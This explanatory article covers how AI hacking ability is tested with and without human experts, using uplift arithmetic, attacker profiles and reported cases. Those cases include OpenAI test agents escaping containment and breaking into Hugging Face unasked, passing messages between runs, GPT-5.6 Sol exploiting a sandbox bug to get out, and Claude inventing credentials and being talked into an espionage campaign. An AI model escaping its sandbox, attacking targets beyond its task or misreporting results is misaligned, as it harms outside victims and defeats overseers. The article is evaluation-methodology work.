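# Testing AI hacking ability with and without a human expert

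## What it means to test a model alone or with an expert

Evaluators test an AI model's hacking ability in two main ways. In autonomous mode, they give the model a goal and a computer environment, and nobody helps it during the run. In expert-steered mode, a security expert works with the model throughout. The expert chooses directions, supplies context, corrects errors and judges results. The expert also uses the commands, code and exploits that the model proposes. AI companies and government institutes run these tests to learn what a model would add to an attacker's abilities. A model can score very differently in the two modes, and either score can be higher.

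### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also includes weak security procedures and internal controls, so a careless password-reset routine counts as well as a bug in the code. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the weakness. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, notes that an attacker needs both the ability to exploit it and a path to reach it.

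A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which a player finds and exploits a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. In the usual competition format, every team gets the same descriptions and files, harder challenges earn more points, and a team proves it has solved a challenge by submitting the flag (Tang, Janis and colleagues, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026).

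A cyber range is a simulated network, bigger than a CTF challenge. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes it as a safe, legal environment for practising hands-on skills. Ranges can test whether an attacker can chain many steps across several machines, while a CTF challenge mostly tests one skill. The range in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a company network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

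A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is software that connects the model to tools. It sends the model a prompt, runs the command the model writes, returns the output to the model, and repeats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as an LLM plus a harness.

A model's score depends heavily on its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a 50-task coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The difference is between one solved task and six, and the two runs may not have used equal computing resources, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, a score always describes a model and a harness together, even when a report says only that "the model solved 40%".

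### Who does which job

There are many arrangements between a person asking a chatbot for advice and an agent running without human help. Product labels like "copilot" or "autonomous" don't distinguish them well. It is more useful to ask who sets the goal, who picks the next step, who executes it, and who judges the result.

| Case | Sets the goal | Picks the next step | Executes it | Judges the result |
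|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant; a person types its commands | Person | Person, from the model's proposals | Person | Person |
| Agent that takes one subtask at a time | Person | Person between subtasks, agent within them | Agent | Person, after each subtask |
| Agent with occasional corrections | Person | Agent, unless the person overrides it | Agent | Agent, with a person watching |
| Delegation | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent; the person may check the final answer |
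| Full autonomy | Evaluator, before the run | Agent | Agent | Agent during the run, a scorer at the end |

Expert-steered mode covers the top three rows, provided that the person is a security expert. Delegation and full autonomy are similar, but delegation is a way of using a model, and the user, expert or not, might still answer a question or nudge the agent once. Autonomous mode is a test condition that allows no interventions, where an intervention is any human input after the start that changes what the model does next.

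A human sets the goal in every row, including the last. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack vulnerable networks autonomously, but added that its staff had explicitly directed the model to do so and had given it network access. A human can also do some of the other jobs through the wording of the goal. For example, adding "start with the login page" to "get into this network" picks the first step for the agent, which would otherwise make every choice itself.

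Other papers also propose scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long history of such scales back to a ten-level scheme for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) instead sorts hacking tools by which phases of work the software does unaided: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating.

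Mayoral-Vilches also shows that the human role in judging results is easy to overlook. XBOW, an AI penetration tester (a tool that attacks systems with permission in order to find their flaws), topped the leaderboard of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne in 2025. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submission. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that XBOW was semi-autonomous, because a human who can veto at even one point is part of the system. He works for a company that builds a rival tool, and his conclusion is slightly hasty. A review after the agent has finished doesn't change what the agent does next, so it isn't an intervention under the definition above. But it does change what counts as a success, because the reviewers have thrown out the agent's mistakes. It would be fair to say that XBOW found the bugs alone and humans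 judged them. CTF challenges mostly avoid this problem because a flag is either right or wrong.

The bigger problem with such scales is that they describe what a product lets its user do, rather than what the user actually does. Tang and colleagues surveyed 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition and then read the logs of the chat assistant they had supplied. Before the event, 61% expected to refine solutions with the AI, and 63% expected to use it to confirm their own ideas. But during the event, the most common strategy was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". An evaluator therefore has to read the logs to know which row of the table a run belongs in.

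### One puzzle, three ways

Suppose a CTF challenge consists of a single line of scrambled letters and the clue "Caesar owned a mirror". The author has shifted every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which is Caesar's old cipher, and has then written the result backwards. (Any current model would solve this in seconds. It is only here to show who does what.)

With a chat assistant, the player carries out every action. The player pastes in the line and the clue, and the model proposes a Caesar cipher and writes a short script that tries all 25 shifts. The player runs the script, gets 25 lines of what looks like gibberish, and notices that line 13 contains "eht", which is "the" backwards. The player then makes the decisive choice to reverse the line, reads the flag and submits it.

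But the player could also paste all 25 lines back into the chat, ask what to do now, and run whatever comes next. The person would do all the typing but make none of the decisions about the attack. This happens often in practice. In the competition logs, the median gap between a suggested command and the participant's message with its output was 23 seconds, and participants almost never rejected a command after review (under 1%). Participants with high expertise did this too. The challenge writer, who reviewed some of the logs for Tang and colleagues, thought such users were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer. A study can therefore pair experts with a model and still measure something close to the model's ability alone, though the work goes more slowly.

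Now suppose an expert watches an agent work on the puzzle. The agent writes and runs the script, gets gibberish, decides that the cipher must be a harder one, and starts an elaborate analysis. After a few minutes, the expert types "read line 13 backwards", and the agent finishes. Without that single four-word intervention, the run might well have failed.

Tang and colleagues call this arrangement "pair hacking" and describe a real case. An agent had to find a password in a program with a graphical window, but its environment had no display, and it used up its budget trying to open the program. On a second try, a human told it to study the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. A log should record the two pieces of advice separately from the supplied file, because advice draws on expertise, while supplying the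 file mostly made up for a limit in the test environment.

In autonomous mode, the agent gets the line, the clue and a budget. It may or may not notice "eht", and nobody gives it a hint. When it submits a flag or runs out of budget, a script compares its answer with the right one, and the evaluator records a success or a failure. If the agent gets stuck in an elaborate analysis, that counts as a plain failure, even if one short hint would have cut the analysis off.

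### From advice to supervision

The rows of the table also roughly follow the order in which practice developed. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) describe the change as a move from AI-guided humans to human-guided AI. With PentestGPT, a research system from 2023, the model planned while a person ran the commands, checked the output and corrected the strategy. Their own 2025 system, CAI, runs the commands itself and makes human oversight optional. Most of them work for the company behind CAI, so their account naturally ends with their own product, but testing practice has moved in the same direction. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 by probing models through chat, then moved to CTF challenges, and then to ranges.

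The AI Security Institute published the latest result of this kind on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. That range has stronger security controls than the 32-step one, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may behave differently.

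Experts still matter in testing now that models can do this, but their typical place in the table has moved from the top row towards the third, and it is less clear how much they add.

### Three success rates and two differences

Answering that question takes up to three measurements on the same tasks. Call the success rate of people working alone H, that of the model working alone A, and that of people working with the model HA. Each of these conditions is an arm of the study. Two subtractions matter:

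- Uplift = HA − H. This is what people gain from having the model.
- Gain from steering = HA − A. This is what the model's results gain from having the person.

In an invented case, experts alone solve 30% of a set of challenges, the model alone solves 50%, and experts with the model solve 65%. The uplift is 65 − 30 = 35 percentage points, and the gain from steering is 65 − 50 = 15 points. Quoting only the uplift would make the partnership sound impressive, though 20 of those 35 points could be gained by running the model without the experts.

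Steering can also make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a non-hacking experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | H | A | HA | Uplift | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hacking example | 30% | 50% | 65% | +35 | +15 |
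| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

Tested alone, the AI would have scored 73% on both tasks, which wouldn't have shown that adding a person would hurt on one and help on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule it. This hypothesis sounds plausible for hacking too. But in over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is rather different from an expert supervising an agent that acts for hours.

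They use "human augmentation" to mean that the human and AI together beat the human alone, which is the same as uplift above zero. "Synergy" is stricter and requires the pair to beat both the human alone and the AI alone. On the bird task, the pair scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, which is the gain from steering, but only 9 points higher than the human alone, who was the better of the two.

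A study that leaves out an arm cannot report both differences. In the invented example, if a study drops the model-alone arm, as a randomised trial of uplift may do, the uplift is still 35 points. But A could now be anything from 0% to 100%, so the gain from steering could be anything from +65 to −35 points. If the study drops the human-alone arm instead, the gain from steering is still 15 points, but the uplift becomes just as uncertain. With only the two solo arms, H and A, a researcher can calculate that uplift exceeds the gain from steering by 20 points, because (HA − H) − (HA − A) = A − H, but cannot calculate either one. A test in autonomous mode has only one arm, so it cannot measure either difference.

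Most studies lack at least one arm. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, from 420 papers in many fields. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Across the full set, people with AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than people without it. In the 171, the combination scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the better of the two working alone. These averages cover very different tasks, and the 171 may be an unusual subset, so they can't be used to estimate what an expert adds in a cyberattack. The 2024 review also had no studies of tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone. In hacking, this is one of the cases an evaluator would most like to know about, because H and A are both zero while HA is above zero.

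Even with all three arms, subtracting one score from another is informative only if the arms use the same challenges, model and harness, comparable people, and similar time and budget. The harness is the easiest of these to get wrong. In the university competition, the participants had a chat assistant, while the autonomous agents ran on the same family of models in harnesses that could execute long sequences of commands. Subtracting one group's score from the other's would mix the effect of the human with the effect of the harness.

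## Which attackers each test tells us about

Few evaluators have the resources to run every arm of a study with every kind of user. It makes sense to start with the attacker who worries them most and what keeps that attacker from doing more harm today. They can then choose a test whose score would show whether the model loosens that limit.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would affect the cyber threat unevenly, helping some attackers more than others, although skilled and unskilled attackers, state and non-state, were all already using it. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of AI attack agents, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability uplift, where software does work that used to need a specialist, from throughput uplift, where an attacker can run many attacks at once without a break. They use "uplift" more loosely than the earlier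 definition, HA − H. The models in their survey are out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a test can detect one kind of help and miss the other.

### What holds each attacker back

A novice can install a program and type a request, but doesn't know how to break into anything. They can't choose between two lines of attack or tell a real finding from an invented one, so they can do little except hand the whole job to the model. An evaluator worried about novices therefore wants to know how often the model succeeds with almost no steering, and autonomous mode comes close to measuring that. In the notation used earlier, H is about zero for a novice. If the novice adds nothing, HA is about the same as A, so the uplift, HA − H, is roughly A.

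This is only an estimate. A novice may describe the goal badly or stop a run that was about to succeed. Evaluators also often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, while a novice using the public version has to get past its refusals. The estimate is only useful once A is well above zero. When models could barely attack anything unaided, A was a poor guide to what novices could do with them, because any help novices got came from asking questions and learning from the answers.

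A technically able non-specialist, such as a web developer or system administrator, can do more. They can run tools, read error messages and notice when an agent keeps repeating the same actions without progress. But they lack the specialist knowledge for particular steps, and today they would have to learn it or find someone who has it. So the useful measure is expert hours saved, the time a specialist would have needed for the parts the model did. A developer who completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step range in an afternoon with a model and no specialist would have saved roughly 20 expert hours by the institute's estimate.

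Neither mode quite represents the developer. Autonomous mode leaves out the developer's contribution, and expert-steered mode relies on someone better qualified. The developer's success rate probably lies between the two scores, but it may not, because steering can also make results worse. An uplift trial with such developers as participants would measure it directly, a method that the research organisation RAND has used.

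For a criminal group that attacks many targets, knowledge is not the problem. Most of its victims are ordinary organisations with ordinary weaknesses, and its income depends on how many of them it can get through. It runs out of staff time, so the figure to watch is operator minutes per target. The success rate matters too, but only in combination with the minutes:

breaches per day = (operator minutes available ÷ operator minutes per target) × success rate

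Suppose an operator works 480 minutes a day. Attacking one target by hand takes the whole day and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3 breaches a day. If an agent needs only 10 minutes of the operator's attention per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, the operator can make 48 attempts and average 2.4 breaches a day, provided that enough agents can run in parallel. The agent succeeds one-sixth as often per attempt but produces eight times as many breaches a day, so an evaluator who looked only at the 5% success rate would underestimate the threat.

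Running the agent may cost much less than even ten minutes of a skilled person's time. Xu and colleagues cite a research system that gained control of a machine in 60% of runs, at an estimated 30 to 60 cents a run, or 50 cents to a dollar per success. Autonomous mode gives the evaluator the success rate and the running cost. It excludes human work during the run, but the evaluator still has to time how long people take to choose the target, launch the agent, and check whether a claimed success is real.

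A state team attacking hardened targets has skilled staff and can spend months on one network, but it has too few people of the highest skill, and even they can't break into some targets. A model could help such a team by saving expert hours or by making new tasks feasible. An evaluator can measure both in expert-steered mode by comparing experts who use the model with experts who work without it. The hours saved are the difference in time on tasks that both groups finish. A task is newly feasible if the experts fail at it alone, even with a generous budget, and succeed with the model. Autonomous mode can miss both benefits. If an agent gets nine-tenths of the way into a network and then always gets stuck at the same place, its end-to-end success rate is zero, but it has done nine-tenths of the work for an expert who can get past that place.

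Finally, an AI might attack with no human behind it. Such an attack depends on the AI's ability, its access to networks and tools, and whether it tries. Only autonomous mode measures that ability, and the ban on interventions has to be strict because one helpful hint would make the result irrelevant to this kind of attacker. A score from expert-steered mode would be misleading because it would include help from an expert the AI wouldn't have. But even a strict autonomous test usually gives the model an attack as its goal, so it can't show whether the model would start one unasked.

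### Who did what in three real cases

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. The group, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the humans and the model divided the work. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

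The human operators kept only a few tasks for themselves. They picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. They then approved the move from scouting to attack and the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take.

Anthropic also compares how long the agent and the human operators worked on two parts of the attacks. To find and exploit a weakness, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. To copy and sort a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times went with the shortest agent times, and the longest with the longest, the humans supplied 3 to 5% of the combined time. That is well below Anthropic's estimate that humans supplied 10 to 20% of the total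 effort. The difference may come from work outside these two parts, such as setting up each campaign.

This state team used the model mainly to save staff time across many targets at once, as a criminal group would. Operator minutes per target would therefore have been a better measure than a test in expert-steered mode, which an evaluator would have chosen based on the type of attacker. The right test depends on what limits the attacker, and that can differ between operations by the same organisation.

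It is also hard to tell how much the operators' approvals contributed. Even a senior expert who reads summaries and approves every plan is closer to delegating than steering, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the operators refused. Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own service, so its estimates omit any planning or checking the operators did elsewhere. It bases its claim of a small human role largely on speed. At its peak, the system carried out several operations a second, faster than anyone could direct by hand.

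The humans did have to check Claude's findings, which a novice would have struggled to do. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The operators had also built their own framework to run many copies of Claude, though mostly by connecting ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but this campaign alone doesn't quite support that conclusion.

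The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had no human attacker. The company didn't know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack "driven, end to end" by an autonomous agent system. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but still supposed that an attacker had either tricked a commercial model or run an open one. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Testing an AI without a human expert tells us about both a criminal who delegates everything to an AI and an AI with nobody behind it, which can look the same to the victim.

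OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require working exploits. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to seal the test environment off from the internet, but the agents got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and broke in to look for them. People had set the tasks and supplied the computers, but the agents chose the target and every step of the attack. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

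OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the tests before this. On June 27 a monitoring alert led them to suspicious activity from the same evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July they took a compromised internal service offline, made fixes, and restarted the tests two days later. None of these decisions gave the AI any meaningful direction. OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and that seems about right.

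The case fits autonomous mode well, and it happened during an autonomous test. But evaluators usually score each run separately, whereas these agents left messages for one another across runs and shared what they had found. A score for one isolated agent would have understated what the group could do. The case also shows the difference between a model's ability to hack and its inclination to do so. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could drop more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that its products use. A hacking score from a test without those instructions is weak evidence of how often the public product would misbehave.

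The third case is a wave of attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers had taken agent frameworks built for authorised security testing and combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency saw no new weaknesses being attacked, and it thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the frameworks were faster and more thorough than people, learned quickly from failures, and were cheap to run at scale. The uplift is almost entirely in throughput, so operator minutes and cost per target are the measures that matter for these attackers, as they are for the criminal group.

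An FBI alert about Artex, the most prominent of these frameworks, says that it enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once (reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI and the NCSC could both be right, because the NCSC was describing the typical attacker, who already has tools, and the FBI was describing people who don't. Neither agency offers evidence of how skilled the attackers were, and Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, notes that both states and criminals use Artex.

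By December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news digest, adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. The digest is a second-hand source, but the arrangement it describes resembles the 2025 campaign.

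| Case | Sets the goal | Picks the next step | Executes it | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Human operators, who also pick the targets | Agent, with human approval between major stages | Agent | Agent, with human checks |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | OpenAI staff set test tasks; agents pick the target | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Artex attacks, 2026 | People, who also pick the targets | Agent, under some supervision | Agent | Not public |

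The attackers in the first case, in 2025, had to build their own framework. By the last case, in 2026, attackers could download one, and copies kept spreading after the developer withdrew the original in October. Attackers no longer needed the skill to build a good harness, because the tool's developer had already built one. An evaluator who wants an autonomous score to represent what novices could do should therefore use the best harness a novice could download, since a weak one would make the model look safer than it is.

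### Do strong models need a skilled operator?

Practitioners argued about this in May 2026, when companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber began describing their experience. In the accounts Axios collected in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the models consistently did best alongside experienced security researchers. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the penetration-testing company XBOW, called a model "a brain without a body" and said it works best with a human of matching skill.

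The main reason was false findings. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were wrong. The error rate fell after the company taught the models about the systems they were searching. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, got one minor bug and several false alarms from Mythos. Cisco, which makes network equipment, called unreviewed output worthless.

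Lee Klarich, Palo Alto's chief product officer, replied that attackers wouldn't face the same learning curve, because knowing how to exploit software is exactly the expertise they have. This doesn't refute Ziegler. Ziegler was talking about what a model needs, and Klarich about who can supply it. If both are right, strong models help criminal groups and state teams straight away and do much less for novices, who have no such expertise to bring. (Both men also have something to sell. XBOW makes a body for the brain, and Palo Alto makes defences against attackers.)

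The defenders' experience doesn't fully apply to attackers, however. A defender has to judge every reported bug before spending time on a fix, so a 30% error rate wastes a lot of effort. An attacker can often just try the exploit. If three reports in ten are false, the attacker wastes three attempts, and the other seven are at least real bugs. Failed attempts make the attacker easier to notice, and the NCSC did observe that attacks with the current frameworks are easy to detect. A criminal group with a long list of targets can tolerate that risk. A state team may lose months of work if one clumsy attempt alerts the target, so it benefits much more from an expert who can screen out bad findings beforehand.

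Software can also take over some of the judging. Cisco's researchers got better results when they told their systems to make checkable claims and then check them. A model that works best with an expert may still work without one. None of the results that Axios collected compares a model alone with the same model plus an expert on the same tasks, so they can't show how much the expert's steering helped.

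Events since May have mostly gone against the stronger claim, and it is no longer plausible that a serious attack always needs a skilled operator. Nobody steered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which found and used previously unknown vulnerabilities. Nobody helped the two OpenAI models that beat the AI Security Institute's hardest range in December either. An expert might still get more out of the same models, but the evidence on that is limited.

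### Easy targets and hard ones

The autonomous score becomes more relevant to novices as agents improve, because an attack takes a series of steps and a novice can't fix one that the agent gets wrong. Suppose an attack on an ordinary network takes ten routine steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that manages each step 75% of the time completes the whole attack in about 6% of runs (0.75^10). At 98% a step, it completes about 82%. That improvement turns a model that was nearly useless to a novice into one that usually completes the attack.

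If one of the ten steps is instead a hard one that the better agent completes only 5% of the time, its overall success falls to about 4%, and the novice usually fails again. An expert who can steer the agent to a 40% chance at that step raises overall success to about 33%, a gain of 29 points. On the ordinary network, steering could add at most 18 points, since the agent alone already succeeds 82% of the time. Real agents can retry and real steps aren't independent, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how the same model can make experts unnecessary on one network and more valuable on another.

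ExploitGym is a good example of where a steered test would add information. OpenAI reports that 198 of its 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym says that some tasks may be impossible. In autonomous mode, an impossible task and a very hard one both score zero. If experts with the model solved 30 of the 198, and experts without it still failed at them, those 30 would be newly feasible for a skilled team. They would also be the tasks to watch with the next model, which might solve them alone.

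What counts as a hard target changes quickly. OpenAI says its agents attacked "hardened production environments". That slightly overstates the difficulty, because the agents used login credentials that people had left exposed in public, but the targets were real companies' systems. Once an agent reliably beats a target by itself, evaluators can learn little more about skilled teams from that target and need a harder one for the steered test.

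The table matches each attacker with a test by what usually limits that attacker. If the limit changes, the attacker belongs in a different row. For example, a state team looking for easy ways into thirty organisations belongs in the same row as the criminal group.

| Attacker | What limits them now | Quantity to measure | Mode that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Knowledge of how to attack | Success with almost no steering | Autonomous, with the best harness a novice could get |
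| Technically able non-specialist | Specialist knowledge at particular steps | Expert hours saved | Neither exactly; an uplift trial with such people, with the two modes as rough guides |
| Criminal group, many targets | Staff time | Operator minutes per target, together with the success rate | Autonomous, plus a record of the human work before and after each run |
| State team, hardened targets | Too few top experts; targets beyond their reach | Tasks newly feasible; expert hours saved | Expert-steered, compared with experts who lack the model |
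| AI with no human behind it | Its ability, its access, and whether it tries | End-to-end success with no interventions | Autonomous for ability; a separate test for inclination |

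## How to test an agent working alone

An evaluator needs a score from autonomous mode for three of those five attackers: the novice, the criminal group and the AI with no human behind it. The run is simple, since the evaluator starts the agent and leaves it alone. The difficult decisions come before the run, and some can change the score as much as giving the agent a hint halfway through.

### Setting up the task

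The evaluator first chooses a task and decides what counts as success. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a guide to designing such tests, ranks triggering a vulnerability, for example by crashing a program, below running unauthorised code on the target. It ranks both below achieving something an attacker wants, such as copying data or gaining extra privileges. An agent that crashes 60% of its targets is much less dangerous than one that steals data from 60% of them, so the evaluator has to choose a specific outcome that a script can verify before testing begins.

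The evaluator also has to decide whether to plant a weakness in the target. If they do, they know the task is possible, so a failure counts against the agent. If they don't, the test is much more like a real attack, but the agent might fail only because the target had no usable weakness.

An agent might start outside the network, on one machine inside it, or with a working login. The more access it starts with, the less a success proves about its hacking ability. The instructions should state the goal but not how to reach it, and they should be worded identically in every run.

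How hard a test is also depends on what the agent can read. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. The model looked through the sandbox software's source code and noticed a bug fix the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the bug, and the model used it to get out about four hours into the run. The run was autonomous because no evaluator helped, but the model got its first lead from the developers' fix, and the test would have been harder without access to the source code.

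### Running and scoring it

The budget is a limit on time, money or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). On its ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens a run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so it might have scored higher with a bigger budget. A failure shows only that the agent did not succeed within the budget, so the evaluator should base the budget on the resources of the attacker in question.

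Then the evaluator starts the runs, and nobody intervenes until they end. Each run needs a fresh copy of the environment. One run is not enough, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for testing agents, found high variation between runs. Even ten runs leave a lot of doubt. An agent with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-run tests, and six or more times in another quarter.

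When a run ends, a script checks whether the agent succeeded, for example by looking for the right flag or a changed file on the target. A person should still read the logs of the successful runs, in case an agent found the flag in the test software without attacking anything.

Finally, the evaluator records how far each run got, because end-to-end success doesn't measure partial progress. The record also shows where agents get stuck. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, an AISI range that tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure provides almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

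### Success rate and cost per success

Two formulas turn the runs into figures that evaluators can compare:

success rate = successful runs ÷ completed runs

expected cost per success = average cost per run ÷ success rate

Suppose an evaluator spends $300 on 20 runs, and 5 succeed. The average run costs $15 and the success rate is 25%, so the expected cost per success is $15 ÷ 0.25 = $60. That is the price of four runs, the average number needed when each has a one-in-four chance of success. An attacker with only $60 could still fail, since all four runs fail about 32% of the time (0.75^4).

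The average has to include the failed runs. A failed run often uses its whole budget while a successful one stops early, so counting only the successful runs can make an attack look far cheaper than it is. The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying against an unchanged target, but a real defender may notice the first attempt and block the second. If no run succeeds, the formula gives no answer, and the evaluator can only report how much the failed runs cost.

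Reports also use "solved" in two senses, to mean either that a model succeeded at least once or that it succeeded reliably. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but that its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, and the second to one who gets a single chance.

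### The human work in an autonomous run

Even in a test with no interventions, people do much of the work. They choose the target, state the goal, supply the tools and define success in a way a script can check. Sometimes they also restart a stuck process. Most of this is unavoidable, but the evaluator may unintentionally help the agent in any of these tasks.

| Human work | Ordinary set-up | Help that would inflate the score |
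|---|---|---|
| Picking the target | Choosing it before any run | Swapping it for an easier one when the agent struggles |
| Stating the goal | "Copy the research files" | Naming the weakness to try first |
| Supplying tools | Giving every run the same toolkit | Adding a missing tool halfway through |
| Defining the win | Writing the check beforehand | Accepting a near miss afterwards |
| Restarting a stuck process | Letting software restart anything that crashes | Restarting an agent because it is on the wrong track |

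Restarts are the hardest of these interventions to classify. Restoring a crashed server exactly as it was gives the agent no new information. But if the evaluator restarts the agent to save money after seeing it repeat a hopeless idea, the evaluator has made a judgement that the agent failed to make, even without typing any advice. Such judgements are much of what an expert contributes in expert-steered mode. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing the restart rule in advance and letting software apply it.

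The test set-up can also make the target easier to attack. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. It notes that an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary copy of the browser.

Choosing the harness is a less visible form of human help. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular gave the success rate of whichever harness did best. That is a reasonable way to estimate what a capable attacker could get out of a model, but a novice may not know which harness to pick. If the harnesses are about equally good, the best score will also be a little too high, because the top harness probably benefited from luck.

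### What to disclose

"Autonomous" on its own tells a reader very little. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes its scenarios as testing whether models can conduct campaigns "autonomously or near-autonomously", and a lot of steering could fit inside "near". To settle the matter, an evaluator should publish:

- the full instructions, and any hints in them;
- the starting access, including logins and internet access;
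- the tools and harness, and how many harnesses the evaluator tried;
- the budget for each run, and whether the model's safeguards were on;
- the number of runs started, finished and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion;
- every human input after the start, with its time and exact content, or a statement that there were none;
- the check for success.

The content of human inputs matters more than their number. Ten messages saying "continue" may help the agent less than one that names the right file. But "continue" is still an intervention if the agent would otherwise have stopped, so it belongs in the log too.

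Exclusions matter because they change the success rate. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its hardest range, the model succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. Leaving that run out is fair, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. Because AISI disclosed the exclusion, readers who disagree can count the run as a failure and get a success rate of 92% instead of 100%.

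### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the 32-step AISI range, would take a person about 20 hours. It has four subnets (separate sections of a network) and around 20 machines, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agent starts with access to the network but no credentials, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps over all ten runs. The three successes account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The two models' overall averages don't show that most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it completed.

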